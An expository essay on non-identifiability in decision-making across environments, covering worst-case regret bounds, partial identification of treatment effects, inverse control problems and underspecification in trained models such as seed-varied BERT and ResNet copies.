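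If the status quo has a known value, a policy maker who looks at worst-case welfare instead of worst-case regret will keep it whatever the data show. Keeping it guarantees that value, while the new policy could always turn out worse.

#### A compromise candidate

A third option can greatly reduce the regret. Suppose tyre P is best on ice in θ₀ but stops 10 metres longer than the best tyre in θ₁, while tyre Q is best in θ₁ but stops 10 metres longer than the best tyre in θ₀. A driver who tosses a coin between them has an expected regret of 5 metres in either world. If the dealer also has tyre R, which stops 1 metre longer than the best tyre in each world, the driver can buy R and be sure of a regret of only 1 metre.

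Tyre R also reduces the margin, because the best tyre now beats its nearest rival by only 1 metre. The theorem then gives a lower bound of half a metre, which is too low. *Le Cam's two-point method* (Han, 2021) gives a tighter bound here by adding each tyre's regrets in the two worlds. The sums are 10 metres for P, 10 for Q and 2 for R. No source-confined policy can guarantee an expected regret below half the smallest sum, which is 1 metre, and buying R achieves exactly that.

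The final choice again has the same distribution in both worlds, so the policy's two expected regrets add up to a weighted average of the candidates' total regrets across the two worlds. This average cannot be less than the smallest total, so at least one of the two expected regrets must be at least half the smallest total.

Half the smallest sum of regrets is not always achievable. In the clinic it is 0.2, while the best guarantee is 0.24. To find the best guarantee exactly, we can plot each candidate as a point whose coordinates are its regrets in the two worlds. A policy that randomises among candidates can reach any point on a line between two of them, or inside the shape these lines enclose. The best guarantee is the regret at the point where the lower-left edge of this shape crosses the diagonal on which both regrets are equal.

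### Does a worst case prove anything?

Someone with a product to ship may be unconvinced by this worst-case argument, because nothing selects the target environment to make their policy fail. Statisticians have used worst cases since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald linked statistics to von Neumann's game theory (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024, *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*), but that history does not oblige anyone to plan for the worst.

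The objection has some force against many proofs of this kind, because the bad case is built to fit the policy. Han gives an example in which a learner must find the best of many options by trying them. The bad case is a world where the best option is the one the policy tries least often, and a different policy might do well there. Chen and colleagues use the same two worlds for every policy, and only which one is worse depends on the policy.

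The same bound holds for average regret, even without an adversary choosing the worse world. The two expected regrets add up to at least Δ, so if the worlds are equally likely, average regret is at least Δ/2. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives the classical inequality behind such results in this way, as a bound on average loss over two hypotheses.

What the objection gets right is that the worlds may not be equally likely. Let w be the prior probability of θ₀, and suppose that every wrong choice costs exactly Δ. The best policy simply selects the best candidate for the likelier world, and its expected regret is

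min(w, 1 − w) × Δ.

At w = 0.99 this is only a hundredth of Δ. Anyone with good reason for such a prior can sensibly go ahead.

But the reason has to come from somewhere other than the source. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ₀ after the policy tries p and sees y is

w × P_source(y | p, θ₀) / [w × P_source(y | p, θ₀) + (1 − w) × P_source(y | p, θ₁)].

The two source probabilities are equal, so they cancel and leave w. Two engineers who start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for θ₀ will still have them after a million shared evaluations, whereas that much shared evidence would usually bring them closer to agreement. A trained model's inductive bias can act as the prior. The resulting choice may be right or wrong, but the source scores do not justify it.

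The clinic's prior has to be quite strong to make much difference. Treatment 1 has a regret of 0.4 if world B is true, and treatment 0 has a regret of 0.6 if world A is true, so the clinic should choose treatment 1 if it thinks world A has a probability above 0.4. At a probability of 0.9 its expected regret is 0.04, and at 0.5 it is 0.2. At 0.4, the least helpful prior, it is 0.24, which is also the best worst-case guarantee.

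### Worlds that differ slightly in the source

Exact source-equivalence is a demanding condition. If two worlds differ even slightly in the source environment, a policy confined to the source can eventually tell them apart, but the amount of source data it needs can be enormous.

The right tool is *Le Cam's two-point method*, which dates to 1973 work by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. It measures how far apart two worlds are by the *total variation distance*, TV, between their transcripts. TV is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event that could happen in a run. A TV of 0 means the transcripts have identical distributions, and a TV of 1 means a single transcript is enough to tell the worlds apart.

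Suppose the policy selects p₀ with probability q in θ₀. In θ₁ it must then select p₀ with probability at least q − TV. Expected regret is at least Δ(1 − q) in θ₀ and at least Δ(q − TV) in θ₁, so the sum is at least Δ(1 − TV), and in one of the worlds expected regret is at least

(Δ/2) × (1 − TV).

Han's lecture states the bound in this form. Chen, Foster and colleagues state it with a constant half as large, and place it in a general framework that also covers learners who choose their own experiments. Setting TV to 0 gives the theorem in ExpEvolve, so the mathematics is half a century old, but its application to AI agents that search for programs is new.

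To use the bound, we need to know how quickly TV grows with the budget. *Information-theoretic lower bounds* (Koehler, 2026) gives a formula for a related measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average strength of the evidence for the true world over its rival. The divergence between two transcripts is a sum over candidates. Each candidate contributes the expected number of times the policy tries it, multiplied by the divergence between its scores in the two worlds.

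Suppose every candidate's average source score differs by 0.001 between the worlds, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each evaluation then adds 0.001²/(2 × 0.5²), or two millionths, to the divergence, which reaches 0.000002 × T after T evaluations. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most the square root of half the divergence, which here is 0.001 × √T. At 250,000 evaluations the bound is 0.5, so expected regret in one of the worlds is still at least Δ/4.

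Pinsker's inequality slightly overstates how well the learner can do. With two candidates and equal margins, we can calculate the best policy's performance exactly. This policy selects the best candidate for whichever world makes the results more probable.

| Evaluations | Lower bound on worst-case regret | Worst-case regret of the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45Δ | 0.46Δ |
| 250,000 | 0.25Δ | 0.31Δ |
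| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.16Δ |
| 4,000,000 | 0 | 0.02Δ |
| 9,000,000 | 0 | 0.001Δ |

If the worlds were exactly source-equivalent, the last column would be 0.5Δ in every row. A difference of 0.001 is therefore enough to remove the barrier in principle, for a learner that can run several million evaluations. The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference of 0.0001 would take a hundred times as many.

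These figures also assume that the learner knows exactly how the noise behaves, which is a strong assumption at this level of precision. Han discusses a model in which an unknown share of the data is corrupt and may take any values. If that share is large enough compared with the difference between two worlds, the corruption can hide the difference completely. In the example above, about eight bad scores in ten thousand would be enough to make the two worlds, each with its own pattern of bad scores, exactly source-equivalent. The learner would then be back at 0.5Δ however many evaluations it made.

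### When the search never varies what matters

Chen and colleagues prove another theorem, with the same bound of Δ/2, for the curable case in which an agent tests too narrow a range of programs. In this case, a single evaluator judges both the programs the agent tests and the one it finally selects.

The theorem concerns two *ideas*, which are high-level features of a program such as its starting arrangement or its refinement step. The score depends on one idea in the first world and on the other idea in the second. If the agent tests only programs in which the two ideas agree, its results have the same distribution in both worlds, and the earlier proof applies unchanged.

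A small example shows the difference from the source–target problem. Suppose a program can use a special starting arrangement, a refinement step, both or neither. Only one of these features helps, and it adds 3 points. Each feature also adds running time, which subtracts 1 point whether or not the feature helps.

| Program | Score if the start helps | Score if the refinement helps |
|---|---|---|
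| Neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |
| Start only | 2 | −1 |
| Refinement only | −1 | 2 |

An agent that tests only the first two programs scores 0 and 1 in either world, however often it repeats the tests. It can select the program with both features and score 1 point below the optimum, but it cannot find out which feature to drop. If it tests the program with only the start, it scores either 2 or −1 and learns this immediately.

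The best program in at least one of the worlds always lies outside the range that the agent tests. If both best programs lay inside it, the same one would have to be better in both worlds, because each program in that range has the same average score in both. That contradicts the assumption that each of the two programs is best in its own world.

More exploration therefore solves the problem here, provided that it covers the right programs. ExpEvolve reserves some of each batch for random exploration. When the scores stop improving, it also directs the language model towards programs that lack the ideas shared by the current top-scoring programs. Variety matters more than volume because, by Koehler's formula, a program that scores alike in both worlds adds nothing to the divergence, however often the agent runs it. If an agent uses 99 per cent of its budget on such programs, only the other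 1 per cent helps it to learn which world it is in.

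## When does non-identifiability do no harm?

Non-identifiability does no harm when a learner can identify the best choice in the target from source data, even if it cannot identify the world. For example, a driver who cannot tell two worlds apart can still choose the right tyre if the same one is best on ice in both. More exactly, if one candidate is best in the target in every world that is source-equivalent to the true one, a learner with unlimited source data can find it and have zero regret. If there is no such candidate, every source-confined policy has some expected regret in at least one of those worlds.

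Anyone who knows θ can work out the best decision, but the data can settle the decision without settling θ. A doctor who is deciding whether to give a drug needs only the sign of its average effect, as *On a necessary and sufficient identification condition of optimal treatment regimes* (2020) points out. The paper considers data with an *instrument*, such as a randomly posted invitation, which changes how likely patients are to take a treatment but affects their recovery in no other way. If patients foresee perfectly how much they would benefit and decide accordingly, the doctor can divide the invitation's effect on recovery by its effect on uptake. The sign of the result gives the better choice for each type of patient, even if the size of the drug's effect is unknown.

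A model can also be badly wrong and still lead to a good choice. In one pricing example from Bertsimas and Kallus, the predicted demand curve is far from the true one, yet the price chosen from it earns 96 per cent of the best possible revenue. They also prove a guarantee for shops whose true demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If predicted demand is never wrong by more than 5 per cent of the size of the market, the chosen price earns at least 75 per cent of the best possible profit. This guaranteed share falls to zero when the error reaches about 17 per cent. A shop can't tell how large the error is from sales records alone, so it needs some other reason to believe the error is small.

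### Parameters that make no difference anywhere

The parameters in U = θ₁θ₂F are harmless because only their product matters. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, work with a larger case of the same kind. They use 1,324 benchmark scores to put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

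σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on this scale and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79 and 31 per cent. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves both predictions unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues settle on one version of the scale by fixing the slope of a benchmark called WinoGrande at 1 and its difficulty at 0.

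Some statements about capability depend on this convention. GPT-5's number is 1.66 times GPT-4's, but after the shift by 100 it is 1.01 times as large. Other statements are true on every version of the scale. For example, o1-mini is about half as far above GPT-4 as GPT-5 is.

Ho and colleagues allow the stretching factor to be any number except zero. A negative factor reverses the capability scale and the sign of every slope, so GPT-4 gets a higher capability than GPT-5 while all the predicted scores stay the same. Choosing the model with the highest predicted score would still be correct, but choosing the one with the highest capability would select the worst model. Fixing WinoGrande's slope at +1 prevents this reversal.

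Redundant parameters can become harmful if the target changes one of them. The settings (θ₁, θ₂) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give U = 6F. If the target doubles θ₁, both give 12F, but if it adds 1 to θ₁, the first gives 9F and the second 12F.

### Different goals, same actions

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies an observer who watches an expert control a system and tries to work out the expert's goal. The system has a state x, such as a position and a speed. The expert plans a fixed number of steps ahead to minimise a cost, takes the first action in the plan, then plans again from the new state. The observer knows how the system responds and how far ahead the expert plans, but not the cost.

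The system is linear and the cost is quadratic, so the expert's action is always Mx + b, where M and b depend on the cost. Many costs may fit the observed actions, but Jin and colleagues prove that they all predict the expert's action exactly throughout the *affine hull* of the observed states. The affine hull of two points is the whole line through them, and that of three points not on one line is a whole plane. The result holds because two rules of the form Mx + b that agree at two points agree everywhere on the line through them.

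An observer who has seen the expert act at positions 1 and 3, both times with the system at rest, can therefore predict the action at rest at position 1,000. If the system is moving, its state is off the line through the two observed states, and the costs that fit the observations may imply different responses to speed. The prediction error is then at most the distance from that line times the size of the difference between the predicted and true M. The error grows at most linearly with distance, but the observer does not know how fast because the true M is unknown.

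In an extreme case, the observer cannot identify any of the unknown parameters and still predicts perfectly at every state. Suppose an action u moves the state from x to x + u, and each step costs

½(x + u)² + ½u² + q(x + u) + ru,

where only q and r are unknown. An expert who plans one step ahead chooses u = −(x + q + r)/2. One observation reveals q + r, and further observations add nothing. The costs with (q, r) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same action at every state, so the observer does not need to know which is right.

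If the expert starts to plan two steps ahead, however, the best first action is −(3x + 3q + r)/5, and the two costs give actions that differ by 0.4 at every state. Not knowing which cost is correct therefore does harm when the planning horizon changes, even though it does none when only the state is new.

Jin and colleagues simulate an expert that plans 10 steps ahead in the source environment and 4 or 2 steps ahead in the target. The unknown part of the cost has three free parameters but the expert's action rule has only two, so the actions cannot identify the cost. One method infers a cost that fits the actions and plans again with the new horizon. Its average error over 1,000 unseen states is 0.16 at horizon 4 and 0.38 at horizon 2. Another method copies the expert's action rule, and its errors at the same horizons are 0.70 and 1.86. Both methods can fit the noiseless source data exactly,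 so the data cannot show which will do better in the target. The first does better because it uses the knowledge that the expert is a planner.

### Identifiable and still wrong

The observer can predict actions far from the data only because the action rule has the form Mx + b. When the assumed form is wrong, such predictions can fail even if the data identify the parameters. Rowan illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic function. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exactly one line fits best, y = x − 1/6, so the data identify its slope and intercept. At x = 10 the line predicts 9.8, but the true value is 100. Anyone who used the line to choose between the option at x = 10 and one worth 50 would choose wrongly, and more data from the same range would not help.

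In Koopmans and Reiersol's terms, the set of structures under consideration does not include the true one. A careful analyst would notice the error because the line also fits poorly between 0 and 1. If a wrong model fit the source perfectly, the analyst would have no such warning.

### Does a model have to be identifiable to generalise?

In Rowan's sense, a model generalises if it predicts accurately outside the region its training data cover. Rowan claims that a model fitted to data does this only if its parameters are identifiable and it has the same mathematical form as the process that produced the data. Rowan sees no clear way to prove this, but argues that a modeller with the wrong form would need extraordinary luck to get the right predictions outside that region.

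In a demonstration with a chemical that diffuses and reacts, Rowan compares four methods. One starts from the correct differential equation and estimates its coefficients, and another selects terms for the equation from a list that includes the correct ones. Both predict accurately outside the training region. The third method puts a neural network inside a differential equation, and the fourth uses a network to map inputs directly to outputs. Both fail outside the region, but the fourth does better than the third, so sharing part of the true structure evidently didn't help in this case.

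These results are consistent with the claim, but they do not show that either condition is necessary. Jin and colleagues' theorem shows that the second is not. Predictions are exact everywhere on the affine hull of two states, which extends far beyond the segment between them, even when the cost is not identifiable. Rowan exempts redundant parameters like those in U = θ₁θ₂F because different settings give the same model. But whether two models are the same can depend on the target. The costs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same predictions for an expert who plans one step ahead, but not for one who plans two.

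Biologists have also found cases where non-identifiable models predict well. Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023), in *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*, studied a model of a chain of signals inside a cell. After measuring one variable under a well-chosen pattern of stimulation, they could predict that variable under other patterns, even though every parameter was unidentified. They could also predict the effect of multiplying any one parameter by a known factor. *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* reports good predictions from two growth models with poorly identifiable parameters, because different parameter settings gave the same growth curve over a limited time. A more flexible model described the existing data very well but was less useful for prediction.

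*A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability* credits Mirams with the warning that a non-identifiable model may predict sensibly near the conditions it was calibrated under but give an unrealistically wide range of predictions elsewhere, for example when a reaction is blocked. A drug may block a reaction, so accurate predictions before treatment are weak evidence of how well the model will predict under treatment.

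The condition about mathematical form is also too strict. Newton's laws do not have the same form as relativity, but an engineer who calibrates a Newtonian model on slow cars can safely apply it to fast trains. Rowan's own definition of generalisation allows a margin of error, and a model whose form is slightly wrong can stay within it.

Rowan's two conditions together are enough for good predictions if the data are precise, but two weaker conditions are also enough. At least one model that fits the source must be accurate enough in the target, and all the models that fit the source must roughly agree on the quantity of interest in the target. If the goal is to choose among candidates, the models need to agree only on which candidate is best.

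### Ruling out a choice without knowing the world

Worlds that fit the source may imply different results in the target, but only within limits, which may be narrow enough to determine the best choice. Statisticians call this *partial identification*. Bellot and colleagues derive these limits for problems like the clinic example, where a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure Z at 1.

The second drug changes nothing for patients who would have had Z = 1 anyway, and the source already shows how they fare under each treatment. It shows nothing about how the others would fare with Z = 1. At worst none of them recover, and at best all of them do. Under treatment d, the recovery rate in the target therefore lies between

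P_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) and P_d(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P_d(Z = 0).

Bellot and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that the clinic can rule out a treatment if and only if its upper limit is below the lower limit of some other treatment. The "only if" part holds because, whenever the ranges overlap, they can construct a world that matches all the source data but where the treatment is not inferior. The full theorem uses a longer formula that also covers choices for a subgroup of patients.

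In the clinic, the recovery rate lies between 0.2 and 0.8 under treatment 0, and between 0.4 and 1 under treatment 1. Treatment 1 could be worse by as much as 0.4 or better by as much as 0.8. Bellot and colleagues call this difference the *preference gap* because they want to know which treatment an AI system prefers. Its lower bound is −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Both are negative, so the clinic can't rule out either treatment. The data still help, since without them both bounds would be −1.

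These limits also improve the clinic's hedge between worlds A and B. World B gives treatment 0 its largest possible advantage, but world A does not give treatment 1 its largest. In a third world that also fits the data, patients of kind 2 recover under treatment 1 as well, and treatment 1's advantage rises from 0.6 to 0.8. To guard against every world that fits, the clinic should give treatment 1 to two-thirds of patients instead of 60 per cent. Its worst-case regret is then 0.27, compared with 0.24 when it considered only worlds A and B.

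Theorem 1 can be enough to choose a treatment if the target is more like the source. Suppose 90 per cent of target patients had good blood pressure before treatment and that, as before, all of these patients recovered under treatment 1 and half under treatment 0. The target recovery rate would be at least 0.9 under treatment 1 and at most 0.55 under treatment 0. The clinic could then choose treatment 1 without knowing how the other tenth of patients would respond. With the same recovery rates among patients with good blood pressure, it can do so whenever they make up more than two-thirds of target patients.

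#### Approximate source data

The bounds are looser if the source probabilities are only approximately known. Bellot and colleagues let the distribution for each treatment be wrong by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, and estimate the new bounds by random sampling. The first bound falls from −0.4 to −0.55, and the second from −0.8 to −0.88. Random sampling is unlikely to hit the exact minimum, which we can calculate by hand here. The first bound equals P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1, where the subscripts are the treatments. The two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and each can fall by 0.1, so the exact bound is −0.6. The same method gives −0.9 for the second.

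#### More than one source environment

Theorem 2 covers data from several environments, each of which fixes some of the variables that the target fixes. The clinic calculates limits from each environment and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each treatment, so an extra environment never loosens the limits. Suppose data from one environment show that treatment 1 cures at least 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 at most 80 per cent, while the corresponding limits from another are 30 and 50 per cent. Neither pair of limits is enough to choose a treatment, but together they show that treatment 1 cures at least 60 per cent and treatment 0 at most 50 per cent, so treatment 1 is better.

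Bellot and colleagues state Theorem 2 as an "if and only if" result, but they prove the "only if" part just for two environments, and it can fail with three. Suppose the target fixes two variables, Z₁ and Z₂, at 1. In the original source, half of the patients have only Z₁ = 1, the other half have only Z₂ = 1, and changing one variable does not affect the other. A trial that fixes Z₁ at 1 shows how the second half respond when both variables are 1, and a trial that fixes Z₂ at 1 shows this for the first half. If 90 per cent of each half recover under treatment 1 when both variables are 1, and 10 per cent recover under treatment 0, treatment 1 is better. But Theorem 2 takes each limit from a single environment, so it shows only that at least 45 per cent recover under treatment 1 and at most 55 per cent under treatment 0, which does not rule out treatment 0. A positive result from this test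 is therefore reliable, but after a negative result the clinic may still be able to identify the better treatment by combining its data differently.

#### An unknown change

All these calculations assume that the clinic knows what the target will change. If it knows only that something will affect blood pressure, then by Theorem 3 it cannot rule out any treatment, whatever the source data are, and the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1. This is because the target might switch every patient's blood pressure from good to bad or from bad to good. Each patient would then have a value of Z that was not observed for that patient in the source, so the source results would put no limit on who recovers. A drug that sets Z to 1, by contrast, leaves 40 per cent of the clinic's patients as they were, and the limits for the two treatments come entirely from those patients.

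## Do trained models with equal source scores behave differently elsewhere?

Trained models that score equally well in the source often behave differently in the target, sometimes very differently. The usual test is to train one design many times, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) ran tests of this kind in several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the source. This is harmful only if the models behave differently in the target.

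### Two tied candidates or two possible worlds

Underspecification occurs when two candidates have the same source score in one world. It is easy to confuse with the situation in Chen and colleagues' theorem, where each candidate has the same source scores in two worlds.

Equal source scores and non-identifiability do not imply each other. The clinic's two treatments cure 40 and 60 per cent of patients in the source, so their scores differ, but the theorem still applies because the clinic cannot tell world A from world B. Conversely, two tyres may stop equally well in August, but the driver knows that one is a summer tyre and will be hopeless on ice. The choice is easy because there is only one world to consider.

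The theorem applies when two models tie on the source and nobody knows the right answers in the target. Suppose two networks, f and g, give the same answers to every source input but different answers to a kind of input that never occurs in the source and makes up 10 per cent of the target. The source data are perfectly consistent with both a world where f is right about all of these inputs and a world where g is. If f and g are the only candidates, each beats the other by 10 percentage points in the world where it is right, so no source-confined policy can guarantee an expected regret below 5 points.

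The networks have to differ on inputs that the source lacks. If two networks both score 90 per cent because the first fails on night photographs and the second on blurred ones, a team can already see this in the source data and choose the second if it expects night photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues also give an example in which the tied models are competing descriptions of an epidemic. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.1 per day, then β = 0.2 with D = 10 days and β = 0.6 with D = 2 days fit the early counts equally well. But the model's equations put the peak at about 15 per cent of the population infected in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. Case counts will distinguish the two cases once growth slows,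 but that may be too late for a city deciding whether to build a field hospital. Epidemiologists can resolve the ambiguity with a different kind of evidence, by measuring the infectious period in patients.

### Same training, different seed

Some failures in a new setting don't come from a tie in source scores. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious ones. The marks help predict the diagnosis in the source, so the model with the best source score has to use them, and every well-trained copy will have the same flaw. By contrast, if copies with equal source scores fail in different ways, the source score doesn't fully determine how a model behaves in the new setting.

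Their test with photographs used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On new photographs from ImageNet, the collection they were trained on, the copies were right 75.9 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on clear photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. The copies varied much less under other changes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points when the photographs were too bright and 0.2 on a separate collection of objects in unfamiliar settings.

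D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in medical imaging. They trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in images of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera not used in training. The copies differed more on these images than on the ordinary test set. For two of the copies, they also compared the predicted probability of disease with how often the disease was present. This relation was almost the same for both copies on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different on the new one.

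In genetics, different models can score equally well because many genetic variants nearly always occur together. A statistician predicting a trait picks one variant from each cluster, and it makes little difference which. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye by making these picks at random. The predictors did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but varied far more on people with other backgrounds, among whom the same variants need not occur together. The rank correlation between the predictors' scores in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups and 0 would mean no relation.

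#### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known case, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. They scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new sentence pairs from the source environment.

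McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs where a particular shortcut fails. The shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the shortcut gives "yes". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across the copies.

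These copies had nearly equal source scores, but the source did contain some evidence against the shortcut. One source pair shares most of its words but is labelled "contradiction", and all 100 copies got it wrong. With enough such pairs in the training data, the shortcut would no longer score well, so more source data could fix this problem.

The good and bad copies seem to have learned distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 copies by basin of the training loss (a region of low error in the space of weights). This almost exactly separated the copies that used grammar from those that used the shortcut.

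#### How much of the spread is noise?

Some differences between seeds are due to chance in a finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a small image classifier and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of copies that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points. Measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

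So the copies are even closer to a tie in the source than their scores suggest, but the differences between them were real when the setting changed. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and found that their accuracy had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that spread, a batch of 50 copies will typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. This gap is much smaller than the one McCoy and colleagues found, and probably closer to what a team should expect when no single shortcut dominates.

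Networks trained with different seeds can also differ in the source itself. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that a small change to an image would not alter a network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars Frost data set, the correlation was as low as 0.311.

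### Language models with the same loss

Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and the *test loss* measures how badly they predict new text from the source. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even a perfect test loss leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined.

The first example is a tiny artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as aabb. Its two rules are that the numbers of a's and b's match and that no a comes after a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the source, and the loss is the same whatever a model writes next. We can still ask whether the model will follow the first rule by adding two b's.

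Reizinger and colleagues trained a small network on this language with 20 seeds. On average, it kept the first rule in 43.7 per cent of its completions of such prompts, compared with none before training. They also trained one version with extra examples that encouraged the rule and another with examples that discouraged it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but kept the rule at very different rates.

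Real text has few sequences with a probability of exactly zero, so the second example allows very small probabilities. It concerns *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Reizinger and colleagues start from a theoretical model of text in which a perfect predictor has this ability. They then build a second predictor that is identical except after certain long prompts, where they swap the probabilities of the two most likely answers. The longer these prompts are, the rarer they are and the less the swap affects the loss. So for any tolerance, however small, some predictor has a loss within that tolerance of the perfect one's but answers these prompts wrongly. A low loss therefore does not guarantee in-context learning, though nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce the second predictor.

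Two models can even give identical outputs and still differ after further training. *Position* describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who placed a small network inside a larger one without changing what it computed. The resulting network had the same pre-training loss as one with the larger design trained in the ordinary way, but their accuracy differed by 10 per cent after further training on a new task. Redundant weights can therefore matter if the target includes more training, although they are harmless if it uses the model as it is.

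#### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) generalises the broken-prompt test to any language defined by several rules together. Most other recent work compares seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new training runs of a family of language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes, and found outliers among them. The largest model has 410 million parameters, which is small for a language model.

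Larger models may disagree less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, while the smaller models' never did. Agreement was weakest on rare words, which fits the idea that the loss constrains models least on what the source seldom contains.

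In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sums of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40 digits. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. Single-layer networks all failed on the longer sums, although they were perfect on sums of familiar length.

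Training a large model hundreds of times to compare random seeds is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, with random weights 80 times and trained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the copies with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test because it did not produce answers in the right form, and the other scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored about 25 per cent or better.

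This shows that the seed can determine whether a language model acquires a skill. It is weaker evidence about models with equal source scores, because the training mixture included questions of the same type, so the failure was visible in the source. The failure also disappeared in the smaller model when these questions made up over 20 per cent of the mixture, with all 80 copies learning the format.

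### Equal reward, different prompts

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. These models are usually trained with a program that gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and in the requested format, and 0 otherwise. The training prompts all use one template, but users will later word their requests in many ways.

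Their Proposition B.5 describes two policies (here, trained models) that answer every training prompt correctly in the requested format, so both earn the highest possible reward. The target also includes a new template that requires a format unlike any in training. On these new prompts, the first policy answers correctly but in an old format and receives the lowest reward, while the second uses the new format and receives the full reward. If a share m of target prompts use the new template and the full reward exceeds the lowest by R, the second policy's average reward is higher by m × R. For example, if a fifth of the prompts use the new template and the rewards are 0 and 1, the gap is 0.2.

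Tang and colleagues call this non-identifiability. It is a good example of a tie between candidates, but not of the theorem, because there is only one world. Everyone knows that a model should use the format the user asks for, so the second policy is plainly better. The training reward cannot separate the two policies, but an engineer can find out which one training has produced by writing a new template.

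Measurements show that the problem occurs in trained models. Tang and colleagues tested models on seven benchmarks of exam, medical and legal questions, first with the training template and then with reworded versions that had the same meaning. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its last column shows the average change across all seven benchmarks.

| Training | Pathology questions, training template | Pathology questions, new templates | Average change, in points |
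|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 43.0% | 42.4% | 0.0 |
| Standard | 48.1% | 41.4% | −2.9 |
| Standard, with five templates | 45.8% | 43.2% | −1.1 |
| PIRL | 49.3% | 48.5% | −0.1 |

Standard training raised the pathology score by 5 points on the familiar template but made the model slightly worse on the new ones. Standard training and PIRL are 1.2 points apart on the familiar template and 7.1 points apart on the new templates, so a team that looked only at the familiar template would see little difference between them. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was less fragile. Standard training lowered its score by 1.8 points on pathology questions and 1.3 points on average.

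Tang and colleagues' remedy, Prompt-Invariant RLVR (PIRL), trains on five templates and gives a badly formatted answer a lower reward than a wrong one, so that the model can learn which mistake it made. It also slightly shifts the internal representation of the instruction in the direction that lowers the reward most, and penalises the model for changing its output in response.

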